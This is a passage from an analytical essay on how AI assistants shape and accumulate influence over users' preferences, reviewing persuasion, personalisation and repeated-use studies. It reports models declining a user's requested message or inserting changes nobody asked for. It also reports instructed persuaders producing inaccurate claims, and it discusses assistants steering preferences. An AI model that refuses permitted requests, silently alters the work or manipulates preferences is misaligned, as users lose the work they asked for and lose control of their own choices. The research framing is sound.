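Much of this would matter only in theory if people's preferences hardly ever changed. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences, on matters such as spicy food, crowds and following social norms. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before and after. The surveys produced 83,024 ratings.

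The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that took place or were under way. They counted an event as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. The table shows how much the result depends on that threshold.

| Smallest movement counted | Share of events after which two to five ratings moved that much |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | 69.6% |
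| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Some of this movement probably comes from inconsistent rating or from answering the same questions repeatedly, rather than from preference change. Participants had picked the six preferences because they expected the event to matter to them, so other preferences may be more stable. Almost all participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. The surveys tracked life events rather than AI use, so the figures describe change in ordinary life, which may well have included using AI for these participants.

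Still, several related preferences shifted substantially after about one in six planned events, which is too often to ignore. A reward model that fitted someone perfectly in January could be wrong about some of her preferences by spring, even if the assistant hadn't influenced her.

### Short tasks and regular retraining

Developers can defend the assumption of fixed preferences without believing it is true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the Bradley-Terry model as a "local approximation to a complex feedback process", useful because it makes training simple. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise much of value learning but accept that fixed preferences are a reasonable assumption over fairly short periods, provided the interaction is separate enough from its wider social context. For example, a user who asks for a train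 that arrives before noon will still want one ten seconds later, when the assistant has found it.

Treating preferences as fixed is an approximation that gets worse as tasks get longer and the assistant says more. An hour-long conversation about where to live could change what a person wants before it ends. Even short tasks can rely on old preference data, because the reward model behind a ten-second answer may have been trained on comparisons that people made a year earlier.

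The obvious remedy for old data is retraining. Son and colleagues let the scores in the Bradley-Terry model vary over time and give older comparisons less weight, multiplying a comparison's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step back in time. If γ is 0.7 per month, Ruth's January choices count about 0.17 times as much as her June ones (0.7⁵). The model then estimates that she picks A 37% of the time, a score gap of −0.52, which at least puts B ahead. With γ at 0.5, the estimate is 32%, close to the true 30%, but the January data have almost no effect. If her preferences had stayed the same, that would waste useful data.

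In Son and colleagues' experiments, this method did much better than standard training when preferences drifted and about as well when they didn't. The researchers created the drift artificially, in some experiments by switching from one reward model to another to label the data. The results show that the method can follow a change in preferences, but real people's preferences may change in ways that are harder to follow.

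An assistant could also track a user's changing preferences by remembering their conversations. Li and colleagues tested this with 360 simulated users, some of whose preferences changed after life events such as becoming a chief executive. The users mentioned the event but didn't state the new preference at the time. Models then had to pick the most suitable of five replies, one of which often fitted the old preference. All 25 models in the main test were less accurate when a preference had changed, but by only 2.7 percentage points on average. They also did badly on preferences that hadn't changed, partly because the researchers had kept only difficult questions.

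A smaller test of two newer models gives clearer evidence about changing preferences. Given only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 27% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively. Assistants would probably follow changes better if they asked about them instead of inferring them.

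### Retraining on preferences the assistant has shaped

Son and colleagues attribute drift to external causes, such as new information or cultural trends. But suppose the assistant caused Ruth's change. From February to May it mostly gave her recommendations, and she got out of the habit of weighing both sides. Her choices in June and the retrained reward model would be the same as if the cause had been external. Retraining would treat the assistant's effect on Ruth as her own preference and make the assistant produce more of the answers that caused the change.

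Small differences can grow in this way. Suppose one user picks A 52% of the time and another picks it 48% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance. After each monthly retraining, the assistant gives each user the style they currently prefer, and a month of that style makes them five percentage points more likely to choose it. After six months, the first user picks A 82% of the time and the second 18%. The reward model was accurate at every retraining, and both users would probably say that the assistant suits them.

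Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. If the developer retrains after Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, he may ask for more conspiracy theories, and the new reward model will correctly predict that he wants them.

Retraining is still better than never updating, which would hold everyone to their old preferences. It solves the problem of stale data, but neither retraining nor adding dates to the data can show whether a preference came about in a way the person would accept.

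A developer could measure how much the assistant contributed to the change by giving a randomly chosen group of users a different version. Suppose people like Ruth initially pick A 80% of the time, and later pick it 60% of the time with the other version but 30% with the usual one. Relative to the other version, the usual one accounts for 30 points of the 50-point drop. The developer must then decide whether to train on the initial 80%, the comparison group's 60% or the current 30%. The experiment can't settle this, because the question of which scores should count is the same one that arose with Bob.

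### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They want developers to align each AI system with norms that suit its role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For an assistant, the norm is the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants and that helps with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best. A good assistant also lets people's values change without manipulating them, and it respects the interests of others.

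They argue that existing training already works partly like this. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they want it for themselves. Their comparisons are therefore evidence about a standard, even though developers call them preferences.

This helps with Bob because the target no longer changes whenever the user's preferences do. A norm against drawing people into conspiracy theories still applies after he has come to enjoy them, just as a doctor's duty not to overprescribe a drug still applies after the patient starts to crave it.

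Norms don't remove the problem, though, because the assistant must still learn what each user prefers, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. If the norm is to help Ruth find a city that suits her, the assistant must still decide whether to go by what she wanted in January or what she wants in June. A norm that permits value change but forbids manipulation also requires a way to tell the two apart, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree is difficult. Bob's case is clear under this norm, but Ruth's months of pleasant conversations about the sea are not.

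Assistants may also affect the norms. People who have spent years with assistants that recommend things without giving reasons might come to think that good assistants do this. If developers then asked those people to judge answers or help write the standard, the standard would change too. This would be the same feedback loop as in retraining, but slower and across a whole society. It is only a possibility, and no one has measured it here. Norms can also be bad to begin with, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that oppressive norms can shape people's preferences against their own interests.

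Even so, norms seem a better target than one user's current preferences. A single user's conversations can't do much to change norms, and if developers publish the norms, people who never use the assistant can object. Developers could reduce the circularity by including people who rarely use assistants when they revise the norms, and by asking them to compare the new version with the old one before training begins.

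## How influence grows with persuasive skill and knowledge of the user

The feedback loop between an assistant and the people who judge it would run faster if each conversation changed their preferences more. Developers keep making assistants more capable, and it seems natural to expect the assistants' influence to grow too. That expectation combines three claims. A more capable assistant might argue better, so that Ruth finds its case for the inland city harder to resist. It might know more about her and choose the reasons most likely to persuade her. Or she might trust it more and let it make more decisions for her, which requires no argument.

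The evidence on arguments is by far the strongest, although nearly all of it comes from models that researchers told to persuade.

### Larger models, better training and more facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest experiments, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. People in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 models that had been told to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The manuscript gives a sample of 76,977 participants, but a summary of the published version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357. The larger figure probably counts some people more than once.

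The table shows how many points various changes added to the average shift in opinion.

| Change | Points added | Starting from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Picking each reply for persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Picking each reply for persuasiveness (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
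| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Post-training is the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. To make models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. With this method, the persuasiveness of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

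Model size mattered less. If the trend continued, doubling the 10.6-point persuasive effect of the leading models of early 2025 would take more than four million times as much computing power. Among commercial models, whose developers had post-trained them in different ways, size was not reliably linked to persuasiveness.

The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is the most relevant to ordinary assistants, because it suggests that a developer can make an assistant more persuasive without trying to. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, although they were the same size and OpenAI presumably didn't retrain the model to win political arguments.

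The researchers also compared eight instructions for persuading people. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more effective than simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

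More claims also meant more false ones. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by 15.9 points on average, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product, though, because telling a model to make things up lowered its accuracy further without making it more persuasive. A rule against false claims may therefore make a persuader only slightly less effective when many true claims support its side, which is rarely the case for a conspiracy theory.

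### Campaign adverts and expert humans

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. The August round used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, and the November round used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. In August, talking to a chatbot raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points. A campaign video raised it by 13.5. (These figures count supporters, so they aren't comparable with shifts on a scale from 0 to 100.)

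The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. The extra time people spent on the subject may explain some of the difference in effect.

Chen and colleagues' two rounds don't establish their conclusion that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 shifted 15.9% of people in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 16.7% in November, but Grok 4, the same model both times, fell from 12.7% to 10.7%. The design also changed in the second round so that chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view, which alone could move the results by a point or two.

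They also found that instructing the models to use facts made the Claude models and Grok 4 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. People changed their minds more in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as phoning a state representative, while citing sources and numbers made no difference. Persuasion may have led to the suggested actions rather than the reverse, since a chatbot might propose a phone call only once the person seems convinced.

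A tougher comparison is with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which humans and AI models tried to persuade 6,923 people. The models ranged from GPT-4o (2024) through Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 (2026). Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments covered British policy questions, and the table gives average shifts on a scale from 0 to 100.

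| Human persuaders | Their average shift | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had every advantage the researchers could think of. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching may have helped slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance.

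Limiting the AI to human length and speed did close the gap. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI's claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This counts against the idea that influence grows because models reason better. At the same pace, the models argued about as well as a very good human debater, and their lead seems to come mainly from how much they can say.

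Factors other than volume also persuade people. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effects on donations were also indistinguishable from zero by then. Each person had only brief contact with the AI, so we can't infer from these figures what happens to someone who consults an assistant every week.

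### What the assistant knows about the user

Two studies found little support for the second claim, that an assistant gains influence by knowing the person it is talking to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that personal information added 0.4 points on average and never more than one, even when models had people's initial opinions, their reasons and details such as age and party. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

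Researchers often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* as evidence that knowing about a user makes a model more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal data had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without such data. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

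Two experiments from 2026 isolate the effect of personalisation better, but their results conflict. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three similar pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and ranked them again. The AI matched its tone to the person's personality, fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values, did both, or did neither. Fitting the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Matching the tone made no reliable difference. People noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced by it, but their ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness and likeability weren't detectably higher.

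Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then gave everyone the same arguments against the experts, in a warm or a neutral tone, with or without explanations drawn from the person's job, studies or hobbies. The neutral version without personal explanations lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal explanations made that drop about seven points smaller on a 100-point scale, but adding both brought it back to roughly the same size. The versions did not differ detectably in their effect on what people decided.

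The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the personal details were more relevant in one experiment than in the other. Someone's attitude to risk is a good reason to prefer one stock to another, but explaining a flood barrier to a nurse through examples from nursing doesn't help her judge whether its budget is too high. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such material diluted the arguments and may also have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them. The assistant introduced each tailored explanation by mentioning the person's background, which would have made this suspicion more likely. Both experiments are also fairly small, so chance may account for part of the difference.

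The choice between three similar stocks was also close, so it was easy to influence. Ruth's choice of city is more like that than like a national policy question. An assistant that knows how much she misses her sister can open with that, and it will matter to her because it is true. The small average gain in political experiments may therefore understate how much personal knowledge influences personal decisions. Companies already offer this kind of advice. In June 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories".

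A good human adviser would also start from what matters to Ruth, so this influence isn't necessarily manipulative. But it is hard to notice. In the stock experiment, a developer that tracked only users' ratings would have seen no change.

### Trust and delegation

There is much less evidence about trust. In the flood experiment, people who thought the assistant competent were more likely to follow it, but they rated its competence after deciding, so the decision may have shaped the rating. Those who said they knew more about AI thought the assistant less competent but followed it more. Across the four versions, 54% to 60% of people who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. Few people switched from rejecting to approving, but every group had an assistant, so it is unclear how many would have changed their minds anyway.

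A more informative experiment lowered trust on purpose. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short warning that the model was biased against their party. These participants trusted the model less, and the conversation corrected their belief 28% less than it did for people who had read a neutral message. Most of the effect remained, so people can learn from an assistant they have been told is biased. Neither experiment shows that people trust an assistant more as it becomes more capable, though this seems plausible if they keep finding it right about things they can check.

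Delegation depends more directly on capability, because people can't hand over tasks an agent can't do. Suppose Ruth makes 100 decisions a year with an assistant's advice, and the advice changes 5% of them, or five. If a more capable agent takes over 20 of those decisions and chooses differently than she would have in half of them, it changes ten. Its advice changes another four of the remaining 80, for a total of 14. The assistant's influence has nearly tripled, although it is no more persuasive.

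These numbers are invented, and the growth isn't guaranteed. An agent that understands Ruth better should predict her choices better, so it would depart from them less often. Delegation increases the agent's overall influence only if the number of decisions she hands over rises faster than the share it makes differently than she would falls.

### From instructed persuasion to ordinary answers

Most of the figures on persuasion come from studies in which a model is told to argue for one side and people state their opinions minutes later. But the argument that assistants unavoidably shape preferences is about how ordinary answers affect what people want.

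Persuasive skill can be treated as a multiplier on an answer's slant. Suppose a completely one-sided conversation about a rent cap shifts people by 13 points, and a less one-sided one shifts them in proportion. An answer that gives 55% of its weight to the case for the cap and 45% to the case against has a tenth of the full slant, so it would shift people by 1.3 points. An assistant twice as persuasive would shift them by 2.6 points, unless its developer also halved the slant. Real effects may not be proportional, but the example shows that experiments that instruct an assistant to persuade can't reveal the size of its unintended influence, because they measure the multiplier with the slant at its maximum.

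Without instructions to persuade, the models in the e-book experiment showed almost no slant, so there was little influence for persuasive skill to increase. However, Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events, written in reply to simple questions, influenced readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) adds that the shifts were subtle and occurred even when the summaries were accurate. This supports the claim that unintended influence exists, but to show that it grows with capability, researchers would have to repeat such a study with weaker and stronger models.

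Opinions about policy, such as support for a rent cap, are usually derived preferences, so many facts together can change them. Ruth's love of the sea is basic, so an assistant's ability to produce 37 claims in a conversation should matter less. Still, persuasion can change more than policy opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations shifted people's moral judgments and that the shift was still there 14 days later. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as convincing as a neutral one, though it was pushing in a direction the researchers had chosen.

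People's stated opinions can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style, and the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Supplying information seemed to explain the changes in attitudes but not the changes in behaviour. A developer therefore can't assume that the model with the largest effect on opinions has the largest effect on choices.

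### What would limit the growth

Chatbots that can out-argue most people in writing are already available to anyone, and better models are unlikely to lose this ability. The newest models in these experiments are older than GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so the measured effects may well be too low for current models. Post-training will probably continue to affect persuasiveness more than model size does, so persuasiveness could jump between two versions of the same assistant.

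This trend is unlikely to continue indefinitely, because readers have limited time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of claims by the same factor. Increasing the AI's claims from 12 to 37 added 4.2 points. If the pattern held, adding about 4 more points would take about 114 claims in total. At the AI's usual rate of about 50 words per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words, or 25 minutes of reading at an ordinary speed, while the conversations in the study typically lasted 14 minutes.

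People who already agree can also be persuaded only a little further. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to its side and 3.7 points among those who started out fairly favourable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* adds that, according to some theories of communication, there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, and that people may not choose to have such long conversations outside a paid study.

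Suspicion also limits a chatbot's influence, though perhaps only weakly. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK in July 2026, found that telling participants about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced the chatbot's effect on them. But the labels in the e-book experiment didn't stop most people from choosing a sponsored book.

Other people limit an assistant's influence too. The human persuaders the AI beat were all strangers to the people they were persuading, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that its advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people know and trust. If Ruth still phones her sister, three sentences from her sister about the inland city might outweigh all 37 claims.

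None of these limits applies to decisions Ruth hands over, since the agent doesn't have to persuade her of anything. Its influence over those decisions depends on how much she is willing to delegate and how often it chooses as she would have.

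## How influence accumulates over months of use

Most experiments so far have measured the effect of a single conversation, but someone like Ruth might have several hundred conversations with her assistant in a year. If each one nudges her towards the coast, the nudges could add up to a new ambition, or each could fade before the next. The outcome depends on how much one conversation changes her and how much of that change is left when she comes back.

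### A model of repeated nudges

Suppose each conversation adds d to the coastal city's total in Ruth's table, and a share k of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. The shift is d after one conversation, d + kd after two, and after n conversations it is

d(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹) = d(1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k).

If k is below 1, kⁿ shrinks towards zero and the shift approaches d/(1 − k). At that limit, each conversation adds as much as fades before the next one.

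In Ruth's original scores, the coast is 0.6 below the capital. The table below assumes that d is 0.05, which she would probably never notice.

| Share surviving (k) | Shift after 100 conversations | Limit | Conversations until the coast overtakes the capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Never |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Never |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 3.17 | 5.00 | 13 |
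| 1 | 5.00 | None | 13 |

A small difference in k can therefore determine whether Ruth comes to prefer the coast. With k at 0.95, she would prefer it within three weeks of daily use, but at 0.9 she never would, however many conversations she had.

The value of k also depends on how often she talks to the assistant. If 95% of a shift remains after each day, the total shift approaches 20d with daily conversations. With weekly conversations, only 70% remains from one to the next (0.95⁷), and the total approaches 3.3d.

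Several things could raise d or k over time. As Ruth comes to trust the assistant and tells it more, each answer may affect her more, which raises d. Hearing the same point repeatedly probably makes it harder to forget, which raises k. Habit also raises k because it shortens the gaps between conversations. In a study of young adults, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), participants who were dependent on chatbots reported that their use had "increased a lot", while the others said theirs had "increased a little".

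Losing touch with other advisers also raises k. A call to her sister might undo some of the assistant's influence. If k is 0.95 with those calls and 0.98 without them, giving them up raises the limit from 20d to 50d, even though the assistant's answers stay the same.

### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes that d is constant, which can't stay true for long. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect that fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. If it faded at a steady rate over seven and a half months, about 94% of it remained from one week to the next. If each weekly conversation added another 12.9 points, the total shift would eventually exceed 200 points on a 100-point scale. Later conversations almost certainly shift people less than the first, because the assistant has fewer new arguments to offer and people's views are already closer to the end of the scale.

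If each conversation pushes by d but is equally likely to push either way, the typical accumulated shift approaches d/√(1 − k²). With k at 0.95, that is 3.2d, compared with 20d when every push goes the same way. An assistant with a slight but consistent lean can therefore change people much more over a year than one whose answers vary by chance, even if their individual conversations have effects of the same size.

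Finally, a brief shift in preference can have lasting effects if the person acts on it. If Ruth signs a two-year lease on the coast in a week when she happens to prefer it, she will live there even if her enthusiasm fades by the following month.

### Whom people want to talk to next

The best evidence that using AI changes later preferences is about whom people choose to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a stranger. Everyone then had a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, assigned at random. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5%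 of those who had talked to a human.

About 68% of the AI group had wanted an AI to begin with, and that share barely changed. In the human group, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently, but most of the gap seems to come from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do so again. They found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The AI's influence is therefore large compared with that of a conversation with a person, but close to zero compared with what people wanted beforehand. This also makes displacement more worrying, because someone who always asks an AI never has the conversation that might have made them more willing to ask a person.

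Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both an AI and a human, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

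| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The non-personal group hardly changed, so the shift probably didn't come from the passage of a month or from answering the same question twice. The shift also didn't require many emotional conversations. In the group that could discuss anything, only about 10% of conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet the two groups moved towards AI by similar amounts. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), the same team calls this path dependence, meaning that past experience with a source of support affects whom people turn to next. They argue that routine use is enough to cause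 it.

The trial has important limits. Participants reported whom they would choose, and nobody checked whom they talked to. Every group used an AI, so the trial can show that personal conversations with ChatGPT have a different effect from non-personal ones, but not how they compare with a month of talking to a friend or keeping a diary. GPT-4o is also an old model. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis covers only the 981 who completed enough of the tasks and surveys. People who disliked the daily conversations may have been more likely to drop out.

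### Repeated use and personalisation

One might expect an assistant to gain influence faster if it has information about its user. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Tailored to you* (2026) with 992 people, who asked an AI for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the AI had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire about their life, personality and hobbies.

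With each session, people felt closer to the AI and rated it as more useful and more competent. These feelings and ratings rose at about the same rate with all three versions. People also shared more personal details, and this increase was fastest with the version that remembered earlier conversations, although people using it didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate.

In some respects, personalisation reduced the AI's influence. After the first session, people using either personalised version were less inclined to take its advice than people using the plain one. The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to tailor answers probably put people off. By the end of the week, participants overall found it more acceptable to seek advice from chatbots than they had before, but those using a personalised version found it less acceptable than those using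 the plain one.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove most of the changes over time. Their design supports only part of that conclusion. Because they assigned the versions at random, they can show that personalisation made little difference to how close people felt. But nobody spent the week without an AI, so the researchers can't separate the effect of repeated conversations from the effect of repeated surveys. The assigned topics also changed from day to day, from what makes a healthy relationship to the participant's own boundaries with someone in their life. People might have revealed more on later days because the topics called for it.

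The study also provides some evidence that AI advice can displace human advice. People who used the plain version or the one with memory became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those who used the questionnaire version ended up more comfortable asking experts than those who used the plain version, with weaker evidence of the same difference for friends. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that an AI drawing on a file of facts feels more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a person. The decline in comfort is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' findings on sycophantic chatbots and satisfaction with social contact.

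### Liking it less and wanting it more

Repeated use can also change different attitudes in opposite directions. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B by directly adjusting its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in building a relationship, while the coldest were formal and did none of this.

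In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But they became more attached over the same period. Each week they reported more sadness when their conversations ended, and that sadness rose faster with the warm versions. By the end of the month, people with a warm version were also 5.8 points more interested in having AI companionship in future.

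For 23% of participants, attachment rose while liking fell. The warm versions caused this pattern in about one extra person in every 23. No single value of d can describe a person with this pattern. The result suggests that developers who train models on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm assistant after a month.

In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The warmth of the AI no longer had a detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship. This suggests that influence takes repetition, but the trials also differ in timing, since people in the longer trial answered at the end of a month of conversations, whereas the others had a month to forget theirs. The researchers also didn't assign people to the two trials at random. Questioning people from the longer trial again after a month without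 the AI would be more informative than comparing the two trials.

### What memory preserves

Kirk and colleagues also gave some of the models access to past conversations. People noticed, but it made almost no difference to how much they liked the AI. Memory could still have a large effect on preferences, because it can sustain an old preference without making people like the assistant more.

Suppose the assistant stores a note in January saying that Ruth wants to live by the sea. She might have forgotten the idea by March, but the assistant still has the note and starts every answer about housing from it. Each mention reminds her of the wish and makes other options less prominent. In terms of the model, memory pushes k towards 1. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), an early review, listed feedback loops that amplify a person's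 existing preferences among the risks of personalised models. It listed greater usefulness and autonomy among the benefits, and warned that the benefits and risks are often closely connected.

An assistant can also keep acting on an old preference after the user has explicitly dropped it. *When History Overrides Intent* tested six models in conversations with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. Over ten rounds, the model and the executive discussed whether this had been right. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the discussion. For example, after agreeing that removing Alex was right, the executive asked for an offer to reinstate him.

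| Model | Wrote the requested message (out of 45) |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 |

Without the earlier conversation, the five models tested this way wrote the message every time, so the request alone did not lead to refusals. Some models altered the message when they wrote it, and across all six models, 36% of the messages written contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology.

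Such changes can affect what people do. In an experiment with scripted replies, 360 people decided to withdraw from an imaginary investment and asked an AI for a letter cancelling it. For 60 of them, the AI wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Three-quarters of the 60 sent it, including 11 who said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel.

The models in this study drew on a single long conversation, so the results may not apply to memories stored over months. Some resistance to a sudden reversal is also reasonable. A good adviser who had just spent an hour hearing why Alex had to go would probably ask what had changed.

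Sometimes people want an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. The same paper describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn to design the program himself. When he later asked for some anyway, the assistant reminded him of the rule and declined, and he was delighted. The assistant's memory helped him keep to a goal he had chosen on reflection, despite a momentary wish to finish sooner.

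The two cases differ mainly in who decided that the past should count. The programmer had set a rule for his future self, while the executive had only expressed opinions, which the models treated as commitments. This distinction helps, but people can also outgrow rules they set for themselves. Suppose Ruth once told her assistant never to let her take a job just for the money, and she now wants to accept one. The assistant could remind her once of what she said and when, then write the acceptance email if she still wants the job. If it had only inferred the rule from her past choices, it would have a much weaker reason to mention it.

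### From weeks to years

Nearly all of these longer studies measured how people feel about AI and other advisers, not what they want in the rest of their lives. One exception gives some reason to doubt that influence accumulates. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians each discussed one topic with an AI once a week for four weeks, either climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. People who started out highly convinced of their own arguments mostly stayed that way. They reported more change when asked how far the conversation had altered their views, so feeling influenced may be a poor guide to actual influence.

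This is weak evidence about assistants that lean consistently one way. The platform encouraged participants to look for mistakes in the AI's arguments, and nobody had to move towards a particular position. If the conversations pushed people in different directions, the model would also predict little accumulation.

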